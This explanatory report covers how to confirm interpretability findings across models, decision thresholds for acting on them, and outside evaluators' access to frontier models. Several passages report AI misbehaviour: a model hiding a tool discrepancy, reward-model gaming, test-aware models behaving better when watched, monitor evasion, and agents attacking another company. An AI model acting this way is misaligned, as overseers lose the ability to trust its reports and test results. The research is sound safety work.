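When a finding fails in the target model, there are five main explanations. The target may not show the behaviour, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. Her measure may be insensitive, or the target may produce the behaviour through a different mechanism. Finally, the original claim may have been false even in the proxy. Four follow-up checks separate them:

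| Explanation | Target shows the behaviour | Measure detects a known positive | Another layer or strength works | Result holds in the proxy under stricter controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour absent | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong layer or strength | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insensitive measure | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Different mechanism | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| False original claim | Yes or no | Yes | No | No |

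Any two rows of the table differ in at least one column, so the checks together can distinguish all five explanations. The known positive shows whether the measure is insensitive, and retesting the proxy shows whether the claim is false. Searching other settings shows whether the test used the wrong layer or strength. If that search also fails, the target's ordinary behaviour shows whether the model lacks the behaviour or produces it through a different mechanism.

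The researcher should check her measure first because this takes the least work. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) checks its measure on a known positive, a model trained to detect steering. That model's average scores on injected and ordinary trials were about five standard deviations apart (d′ = 5.15). For the agreement test, she could instruct the target to accept every suggestion from the user. If her grader's scores show no increase in agreement, she should fix the grader before repeating the ablation.

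Next, she can count how often the target model agrees with wrong users when she does not intervene. If it almost never does, she has already planned to treat the result as inconclusive. Concept injection offers no such baseline, because the model's report depends on the intervention. An experimenter therefore has to try different layers, injection strengths and prompts before concluding that the ability is absent.

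If the target does agree with wrong users, she can search more layers and strengths, and again confirm any success on new questions. To look for a different mechanism, she can patch the whole residual stream from a run without the user's guess into a run that includes it. If this changes the answer but patching along her direction does not, the target probably represents the relevant information in another form.

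Retesting the proxy requires controls that could expose a false finding. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that a random vector of the same length controls for the size of a disturbance but not for the damage it does. The researcher could adjust each random direction until it raises the proxy's loss on ordinary text as much as her own direction does. If the random directions then reduce agreement as much as hers, her original finding was probably wrong.

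A test can fail for more than one reason. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that the Llama replication failed mainly because concepts were injected at the wrong layer, but the small number of concepts, the prompt and the stricter grading may also have contributed. Their success means that Llama probably has the behaviour to some degree, but it does not show that Llama and Claude use the same mechanism.

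### The experiment that only Claude can settle

Lindsey advised Macar and colleagues, but their study used only open models. They warn that more capable or differently trained models may behave differently, and the open models themselves differ in their best layers, their responses to prompts and perhaps their mechanisms. It is therefore a hypothesis that Claude has gates like Gemma's, and another that Anthropic's training made Claude's gates weaker than Llama's.

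In a decisive behavioural test, the experimenter would inject the vector for a concept such as oceans into an early turn of a conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, then remove it before asking a question. In some runs the question would be whether the injected thought was about oceans, and in others whether it was about an unrelated concept. If Claude can identify the injected concept, "yes" should become much more likely only for oceans. If it detects only that something is unusual, or merely becomes less confident, the probability of "yes" should shift by a similar amount for both questions.

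To separate these last two possibilities, the experimenter could ask Claude whether the trial was a control trial with no injection. Claude should normally say "yes" when nothing was injected. An injection that only lowered Claude's confidence would move its answers closer to an even split between "yes" and "no", whereas one that Claude detected could make it reliably answer "no". The test should use hundreds of concepts and record the logits as well as the answers.

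Testing the mechanism requires a second experiment. The experimenter would look for features in Claude that promote "no" on the detection question, then reset them to their normal values during an injection. If Claude works like Gemma, resetting these features should reduce detection much more than resetting a similar number of unrelated ones. Anthropic has built a transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Haiku was weaker than Opus 4.1 at reporting injections, so a failed test on Haiku would be hard to interpret.

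Both experiments require internal access to Claude, and no published result from either appears to exist as of October 2026.

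## How much confirmation is enough before acting

Companies cannot always wait for experiments as decisive as those proposed for Claude. Whether they should wait depends on how they plan to use a finding. In the running example, the company that owns the 70-billion-parameter model might have enough evidence to use the agreement direction as an extra monitor, but not enough to drop another safeguard and rely on that monitor instead.

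### A threshold for each action

Let p be the probability that a claim holds in the target. Let B be the benefit of acting on it if it is true and C the cost of acting on it if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (C + B).

Only the ratio of C to B matters, so any unit will do. All the costs, benefits and probabilities below for the running example are invented.

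| Action | C | B | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next experiment | 1 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Add an extra monitor | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Remove the direction from the deployed model | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Drop another safeguard | 20 | 1 | 0.952 |

Mistakes tend to be serious when they are hard to detect or reverse. A monitor that doesn't work wastes some of the reviewers' time. Dropping a safeguard saves a little money if the claim behind the decision is true, but if it is false, users lose protection and nobody may notice for months.

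The monitor is low-risk only if it doesn't make people less careful. Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. If staff came to trust a useless monitor and checked less themselves, C might be 8 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from 0.20 to 0.67.

### Updating on a probe and a causal test

The researcher's claim is now that, in real conversations, removing the direction would substantially reduce the target's agreement with users who are wrong. She starts with a probability of p = 0.5 that this is true, below the 65% she gave for passing the ablation test, because removing the direction can work on her questions and fail elsewhere.

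She thinks the probe would pass with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, since activations often contain information that the model doesn't use. If the probe passes,

p = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.69.

She then runs the causal test, which requires ablation, steering and all the controls to come out as planned. A true claim would pass with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.1. A pass raises p to

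(0.69 × 0.8) / (0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1) = 0.95,

and a failure lowers it to

(0.69 × 0.2) / (0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 0.9) = 0.33.

| Evidence so far | p | Add monitor? | Remove direction? | Drop safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |
| Probe failed | 0.14 | No | No | No |
| Probe passed | 0.69 | Yes | No | No |
| Probe passed, causal test failed | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |
| Both passed | 0.947 | Yes | Yes | No |

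Once the probe has passed, the company should add the monitor without waiting for the causal test, because the result wouldn't change that decision. The result does affect whether the company should remove the direction. The test has a 58% chance of passing, and removing the direction after a pass is worth 0.947 × 2 − 0.053 × 6 = 1.58 units on average. The test is worth up to 0.58 × 1.58, or about 0.92 units, and the company should skip it if it costs more than that.

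Two passes still aren't quite enough to drop the safeguard, because the odds are 18 to 1 and dropping it requires better than 20 to 1. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely enough for that gap to mean much, so it is sensible to look for a different kind of evidence.

### Tests that share a flaw

The 0.95 figure assumes that a false claim that passes the probe is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the causal test. This is doubtful if both tests use the same questions and grader. In the extreme case, every claim that passes the causal test would also have passed the probe. The probe result then adds no evidence, and passing both tests gives odds of 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1. That makes p 0.89, so the claim has an 11% chance of being false, about twice the 5% the researcher would have reported.

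Reusing data can also weaken a single test. If she had used the same questions to choose the layer and run the causal test, a false claim might have passed that test 30% of the time instead of 10%. The two passes would then give p = 0.86, even if the tests were otherwise independent.

Running more tests can raise confidence only up to a limit if they all share a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw, such as a faulty grader, would let a false claim pass every test. Starting from even odds, a run of passes could never raise the odds that the claim is true above 1/0.05, or 20 to 1, even if true claims always passed. Dropping the safeguard requires higher odds, so no number of further tests with that grader could justify it. The researcher would learn more by asking people to grade a sample by hand, or by giving her procedure to a second team with its own questions.

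### The extrapolator's circle

Sometimes researchers can't test a claim about the large model, perhaps because the model is still in training or the behaviour is too rare to study. The decision to act then depends more on evidence from the small model, which raises an objection that the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks made to animal experiments. To know that rats are a good model for how a drug affects humans, scientists would need to know how the drug works in humans. But if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

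One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least about the model and the target.

Steel replies that scientists need to check only the stages of a process where the model and its target are likely to differ in ways that matter. He calls this *comparative process tracing*, and *Models and mechanisms* proposes it as a way to extrapolate from animals to humans despite differences between species and limited knowledge of humans.

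His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them get cancer more often, but researchers could not ethically run a trial to test whether aflatoxins were the cause, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product attached to DNA, and a particular kind of mutation was unusually frequent. Human cells in the laboratory developed the same kind of mutation. Researchers therefore concluded that the rat was a better model than the mouse, without tracing the whole process in humans.

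They learned less about the size of the effect. Rats had fewer of these DNA attachments than human cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower bound for that in humans. But Trott notes that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in a laboratory, which could account for some of the difference. This matters for the decision rule because B usually depends on an effect's size, not only on whether it exists.

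For the agreement direction, the chain starts with the user's guess and passes through the heads that read it, the direction itself, and the later layers that produce the answer. If the user's guess increases the activation along the direction in the target as it did in the proxy, the stages before the direction probably work well enough, even if different heads are involved. Recording that activation requires little access to the target. The later layers are more likely to differ, because chat training changes how a model responds to users and because those layers may compensate for an ablation. If the company allows only a few interventions, the researcher should use them to test the later layers.

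The circle is less of a problem for her than for someone studying a poison, because the company can run her test in the target model. The proxy was still useful because it gave her one procedure to test instead of hundreds. The circle becomes a serious problem when she makes claims beyond what anyone has tested, such as that the company's next model will work the same way.

Acting on a finding can also make it untrue. Steel cites an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. Almost everyone benefited at first, but landowners then found that renting combine harvesters suited the faster schedule better than hiring labourers, and poorer villagers lost wages. An account of the village economy that was correct before the project would no longer have been correct afterwards.

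A monitor could have a similar effect if the company trained the target to keep the monitor's score low. The target might learn to agree with users without activating the direction. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that models will learn to hide what a monitor is meant to detect. Test results from before the training would then be weak evidence of how well the monitor works afterwards. The company can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's scores out of training and repeating the probe test on every new version.

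### Causal transportability

The computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl studied a formal version of the same problem, called *transportability*. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations might differ. The diagram shows whether an effect measured in one population can be calculated for the other, and which further measurements that would require.

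In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some condition z is. Researchers can then measure the effect of an intervention x separately for each value of z and reweight the results:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z,

where the star marks the target population.

Suppose ablation removes 70% of suggested errors when the user mentions a guess in passing, but only 30% when the user insists on it. If each kind of user accounted for half of the suggested errors in the researcher's test, she would have measured an overall reduction of 50%. If insistent users account for 80% of them in real conversations, the reduction there will be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%. The benefit of removing the direction is then about a quarter smaller than she thought, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to about 0.80.

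This calculation extends a result from one set of conversations to another within the same model. It can't extend a result from the proxy to the target unless the ablation has the same effect on each kind of user in both models, which is in doubt. In the diagram, she would have to mark the process that turns activations into answers as a place where the models may differ. Reweighting can't correct for a difference there, so she needs measurements from the target. Transportability therefore doesn't avoid the problem of the extrapolator's circle, but it identifies which assumptions need checking.

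The theory has had little practical use in interpretability so far. Joshi and colleagues argue that unexamined assumptions about transportability explain why edits to a model's stored facts often fail to generalise. They list as an open question whether the theory can predict which prompts an edit will work on before anyone makes the edit.

### Is it enough that a method works?

Proponents of *pragmatic interpretability* judge research mainly by whether it helps with a measurable task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved toward this approach. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, judging its progress by how accurately the SAEs could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. The team now thinks this was a mistake, because it was unclear what a lower reconstruction error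 meant for any practical use.

The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was largely false. Nanda and colleagues propose choosing proxy tasks by asking whether success would make you believe you had made progress on the real goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and developing more complex ones only if those fail. They argue that more researchers should work pragmatically, without claiming that more ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models are useless.

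One commenter on the post objected that judging research by its expected payoff discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific breakthroughs. The post allows for curiosity-driven projects but recommends that they have a time limit and end with a proxy task as validation.

Joshi and colleagues respond to this approach by demanding that success on a proxy task rule out rival explanations. They illustrate the difficulty with two iron filings that look and weigh the same. One is magnetised, but only a magnet reveals the difference. In their view, SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

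The researcher's numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose her initial 0.5 was made up of two equally likely explanations, that the direction represents deference and that it represents low confidence. Both predict the same results on the probe and the causal test:

| Explanation | Before testing | After both tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| The direction controls agreement and represents deference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
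| The direction controls agreement and represents low confidence | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| The direction does not control agreement in ordinary use | 0.50 | 0.05 |

She can be fairly sure that the direction controls agreement, but she has learned nothing about which explanation is right. If the company wants the target to keep its answers on facts it has learned well, removing the direction may help only if the direction represents deference. The relevant probability is then 0.47, well below the threshold of 0.75. A test that separates the explanations, such as steering when the user has offered no guess, would be more useful than another test with the same expected result under both.

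The actions also require different claims to be true. A monitor needs only a direction that predicts agreement, but removing the direction is useful only if it changes what the model does. Joshi and colleagues suggest a similar ranking of uses by how precisely researchers need to identify a model's internal variables. A classifier works if the groups it separates remain linearly separable. Steering may need only the right group of dimensions, even if several related concepts share them, while editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual variables.

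The pragmatic view seems right when people will see the results of an action quickly. If the company removes the direction for 1% of users and measures agreement and complaints for a week, it will learn most of what it needs without knowing what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues' objection is more serious when feedback is slow or absent, as with a safeguard against something that happens once a year. A record of past success then covers very few of the cases that matter, and people need to know why the method works to predict when it will fail.

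### Claims that something is absent

Dropping a safeguard often depends on a claim that something is absent. The company might drop a test for deception because researchers found no deception circuit, or drop another check on agreement because they believe the direction is its only cause. These claims are harder to support than the claim that a direction has an effect.

Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical analysis that covers only 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. To extend their example, suppose there was initially a 30% chance that the target had such a circuit. If the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere and the search never misses one in the part it covers, the chance that it exists is now

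(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7) = 23%.

Searching the proxy would be even less informative. If the proxy has only a 50% chance of sharing the target's circuit, searching 30% of it lowers the estimate from 30% to 27%. To justify dropping a safeguard with a threshold of 0.952, researchers would have to search more than 88% of the target, and nobody knows how to measure what percentage of a model has been searched.

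A search can also miss a mechanism even when it covers the right part of a model. Barez and colleagues describe a safety team that examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that contributes to deception. The deception might still depend on features whose descriptions sound harmless. Similarly, a team might remove a circuit and report that the behaviour has gone before a backup pathway emerges.

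One recommendation is to report exactly where researchers looked. For example, a report could say that no deception circuit was found among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, instead of saying that none exists. Another is to run behavioural tests alongside the internal ones. Even thorough work on tiny networks gives reason for caution. Two published explanations of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra were later found to be incomplete.

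### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used a new interpretability method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two language models that both start from the weights of the model being studied. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other turns the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original activation, not for writing true explanations, and many explanations contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the text never mentioned.

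The researchers trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. During the audit, they used the explanations mainly to form hypotheses, which they then checked in other ways.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was, for example, Russian. In one conversation, this apparent fixation began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

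Searching the training data gave strong confirmation because the data could have contradicted the hypothesis, and the search didn't depend on the explanations being accurate. Anthropic also needed little evidence before starting the search, because it could find the source of the fault and would lose only some time if the hypothesis was wrong.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. A circuit-tracing graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

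The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph supports the account of how the model reached 491, but the conclusion about planning has weaker support because it relies on the explanations not mentioning deception at earlier tokens.

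A separate experiment shows how such an absence can mislead. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Explanations of activations from just before the middle of the model sometimes mentioned these flaws directly. Explanations from two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits that the training had produced, but they didn't mention the flaws directly. An auditor who looked only at the later layer might have concluded that the model didn't know it was exploiting a flaw.

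The paper also tests, on a small scale, whether a finding carries over from one Claude model to another. Earlier work had found that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. The researchers edited an explanation to replace "rabbit" with "mouse", converted it back to an activation and patched that into Haiku 3.5, which then consistently ended its line with "mouse". The same patch had no effect on Opus 4.6. Adding the difference between the edited and original activations changed the rhyme in Opus about half the time. For Haiku, the researchers had used the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The researchers suggest that the planning in Opus may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, so the failed patch is poor evidence that Opus does not plan.

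### Steering against evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers steered the model away from evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%.

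This was good evidence against trusting the 0%, but it did not establish that the rate in real use was 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. It could also be lower if the vector encouraged bad behaviour in some other way. In earlier work on open models, Buchan's steering against sycophancy also reduced agreement with true statements, so such side effects should be taken seriously. Steering with random directions of the same strength is a useful control here too.

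Anthropic used the same approach on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that suppressing evaluation awareness somewhat increased certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar result by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed evaluation-aware passages, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This method changes text instead of activations, so it is unlikely to share the flaws of a steering vector.

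Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Mythos Preview, Apollo Research cites an Anthropic analysis that found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. Nobody can observe directly what a model believes about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their measure for Opus 4.6 by changing things that ought to affect it:

| Change | Result |
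|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of internal coding transcripts |
| Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness | The measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | The measure was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

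In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested. The two false alarms behind the 4% figure are understandable, because both coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations.

The three checks are better evidence than one check repeated three times, because a flaw in the steering vector would not affect the comparison with real use or the rewritten prompts. But all three depend on the same written explanations and the same grader, which agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure can show whether awareness is higher in one setting than another, but not how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

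The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. The researchers checked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation of any of those tokens showed signs of it. If only 1% of tokens had such explanations, the check would miss the awareness in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of responses. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure found less awareness than the model expressed openly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognise a test.

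Anthropic plans to include these checks in future pre-release audits. That is reasonable on the current evidence, because a false alarm leads to more testing, and a missed case leaves the company no worse off as long as nobody treats a low score as reassurance. Using a low score to justify fewer tests would be closer to dropping a safeguard, and would require much better evidence that the measure rarely misses awareness.

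## How AI companies and outside researchers divide the work

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers could compare explanations of the model's behaviour with the model's activations and then search the training data. Nobody outside the company could repeat those checks. Outside researchers mostly contribute hypotheses, methods and replications on open models, and only the companies can test the same claims inside closed models.

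In a February 2026 study of how models describe their own processing, Dadfar recorded the behaviour in closed models and found activation directions in Llama and Qwen. Without access to the closed models' internals, Dadfar could not check whether they used similar directions. Outside researchers cannot run the decisive tests of concept injection in Claude for the same reason.

The researcher with the agreement direction would be in that position too if the company had refused her access. How much access she needs depends on the test she wants to run.

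### Access levels

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. *Black-box* access means sending prompts and reading outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and *white-box* access also lets evaluators change those internals. Each level also sets how much evaluators are told about the training data, the safeguards and the company's own tests. The last column of the table below applies the levels to the agreement direction.

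| Level | Access to the model | Information | Tests it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Measuring how often the target agrees |
| AL2 | Also logits, activations and fine-tuning | Substantial | Probing |
| AL3 | Also gradients and the ability to change activations | Comprehensive | Patching, ablation and steering |

The boundary between AL2 (grey-box access) and AL3 (white-box access) is not entirely clear, because Charnock and colleagues also mention attacks on a model's internal states under grey-box access. They write that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that white-box access goes beyond the current state of the art.

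Other authors use the same terms differently. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A company could refuse all of that and still let the researcher run every test in her plan. She should therefore ask for particular operations, such as reading the last token's activation at certain layers or subtracting a direction at one of them, rather than for "white-box access".

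The search of Opus 4.6's training data showed that access to information about a model can matter as much as access to its activations. At AL3, outside researchers could run controlled searches of that kind.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a four-level scale for how much confidence an audit provides. The first level is the best current practice. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues don't think the top two levels are feasible yet. Besides internal access, an auditor would need to know that the model she is given is the one users get.

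### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their interpretation, and the Code does not specify what each standard requires in practice.

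The Code is more specific about access for a company's own evaluators than for outside ones. According to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, "adequate access" for internal evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits. Apollo wants EU guidelines to clarify what counts as state-of-the-art access for outsiders.

The Code also considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

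These provisions concern systemic risks such as loss of control, so they would help a researcher testing for hidden deception much more than one with a hypothesis about why a model agrees with its users. The second researcher probably has no claim to access under the Code.

### What changed during 2026

In early 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could test internal models and read their chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

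In May, Apollo Research argued that black-box access, which includes reading a model's chain of thought, was no longer enough for claims about loss of control, because models can be aware that they are being evaluated without saying so. Apollo asked that evaluators get activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect such unspoken awareness. It also asked for *steerable endpoints*, interfaces that let outsiders use the steering a company has developed against evaluation awareness. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it.

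Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the argument for it is sound. If a company reaches a conclusion by steering its model, nobody can properly check that conclusion without steering the model too. The rule would help the researcher only if the company had already used activations or steering to study agreement.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, the team has six people, who get office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They do not have access to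 customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

The announced terms do not specify whether METR's team may read activations. If Anthropic's risk assessment teams can read them, METR's team presumably can too. But raw activations reveal part of the architecture. In the running example, one vector with 8,192 entries reveals the model's width, and a set of vectors from all 80 layers reveals its depth. Anthropic could avoid this by releasing only scores, such as how far each activation lies along a given direction.

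Anthropic cannot veto the findings of METR's team but can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer publication rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

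By early November, METR (2026) had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. One of its employees had also spent three weeks with a colleague from Redwood Research attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A very small team would have to take time from such urgent work to examine a claim about agreement.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC story.

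### Who chooses, who sees and who publishes

Embedding is one of several ways outside researchers can get their tests run. This table gives typical or likely terms for staff collaborations, test packages and secure facilities, because contracts vary and companies rarely publish them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sees the raw results | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff collaboration or fellowship | Outsider and company together | Company, and the outsider if the contract allows it | Both, usually with the company's approval |
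| Company runs an outsider's test package | Outsider, if the company accepts it | Company | Whoever the agreement names |
| Remote experiment on a hosted open model | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |
| Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) | METR | METR's team, within its access terms, and Anthropic | METR, after any redactions |
| Secure facility | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Evaluator on site, and company | Evaluator, after a check for secrets |
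| Glass-box design | Evaluator, from the operations on offer | Nobody outside the secure system | Evaluator, within the contract |

A *staff collaboration* is the easiest to start, because it needs only one interested employee, but it doesn't necessarily give outside researchers access to the company's models. Macar and colleagues had Lindsey's advice on concept injection but worked only with open models. A fellow who works inside a company may be able to run the test, but must follow much the same publication rules as the staff.

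Employees also need to know what they may say. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an engineer who reads about the dismissals may hesitate to answer an outside researcher's question about a specific layer of a model.

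A company can run an outsider's *test package* without the weights or activations leaving its servers, but the outsider has to trust the company to run the code properly and return all the results. OpenAI has already done a weaker version of this. According to Charnock and colleagues, it gave METR a formal statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. The company discloses very little this way, but the evaluator cannot check the statement.

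The researcher can reduce the need for trust by blinding the company's staff. Her code could shuffle the agreement direction in with the 20 random ones and hide the order until the staff had graded every answer. Someone who wanted a particular result would then not know which of the 21 sets of answers to change.

Remote experiments give outsiders the most freedom. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, runs large open models on shared hardware. A researcher writes code that specifies which activations to save or change, sends it to the service and gets back the values she asked for. She can publish the code so that others can repeat the experiment. NDIF is therefore a good place to try out a test before giving it to a company, but it cannot run Claude or any other model whose weights are secret.

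With a *secure facility*, the evaluator goes to where the model is kept. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use supervised document rooms, escorts and personnel screening. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Outside researchers can visit an AI company without seeing all the data they need. This happened at OpenAI when METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the evaluators had planned for two days but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings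 and praised the access they eventually had, but said that worry about deterring other companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a *glass-box* system in which the evaluator can study a model's computations without receiving its weights. The system has three main parts: hardware protections that keep data private during processing (*confidential computing*), a standard interface for requesting measurements, and an output stage that limits what can leave the system. The paper describes three ways to deploy it, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

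For the agreement direction, the researcher might submit her questions and have the system compute the direction at a chosen layer, remove it and report how often the answers change. The system would run the model and send back only the counts, so the researcher would not see the activations.

The output stage is difficult because answers that look harmless on their own can be combined to recover an entire activation. Suppose the interface reports h·v, the position of an activation h along any direction v that the evaluator chooses. With 8,192 independent directions, she could solve for all 8,192 entries of h. Her 21 directions would be far too few. The system could also report only averages over hundreds of questions, or limit the number of requests.

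The paper argues that the confidential-computing hardware is ready for production, but the interface for evaluations still has to be built and tested. Until someone tries it on a large model, it is unclear how much the protection would slow an experiment, or whether the interface could support unusual requests. Interpretability researchers often change their method after seeing a strange result, and a fixed set of operations would make this harder.

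### Why companies refuse

The most serious objection to outside access is that somebody might steal the weights. Hurel and colleagues list model theft among seven kinds of security risk, along with accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Google supported their project, and its participants included AI companies and evaluators.

Evaluators are attractive targets for hackers. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A key that let them read or change the activations of an unreleased model would have been much more valuable to them.

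The usual reply is that evaluators don't need the weights. The company can keep them on its own servers and let outsiders send requests through an interface, with temporary accounts and a log of everything they do. The amount of data involved in each request also differs enormously. For the 70-billion-parameter target, with two bytes per number:

| What leaves the company | Size |
|---|---|
| The weights | 140 GB |
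| Last-token activations from 38 layers for 1,000 questions | 0.6 GB |
| "Agrees" or "does not agree" for 1,000 questions under 25 conditions | 3 kB |

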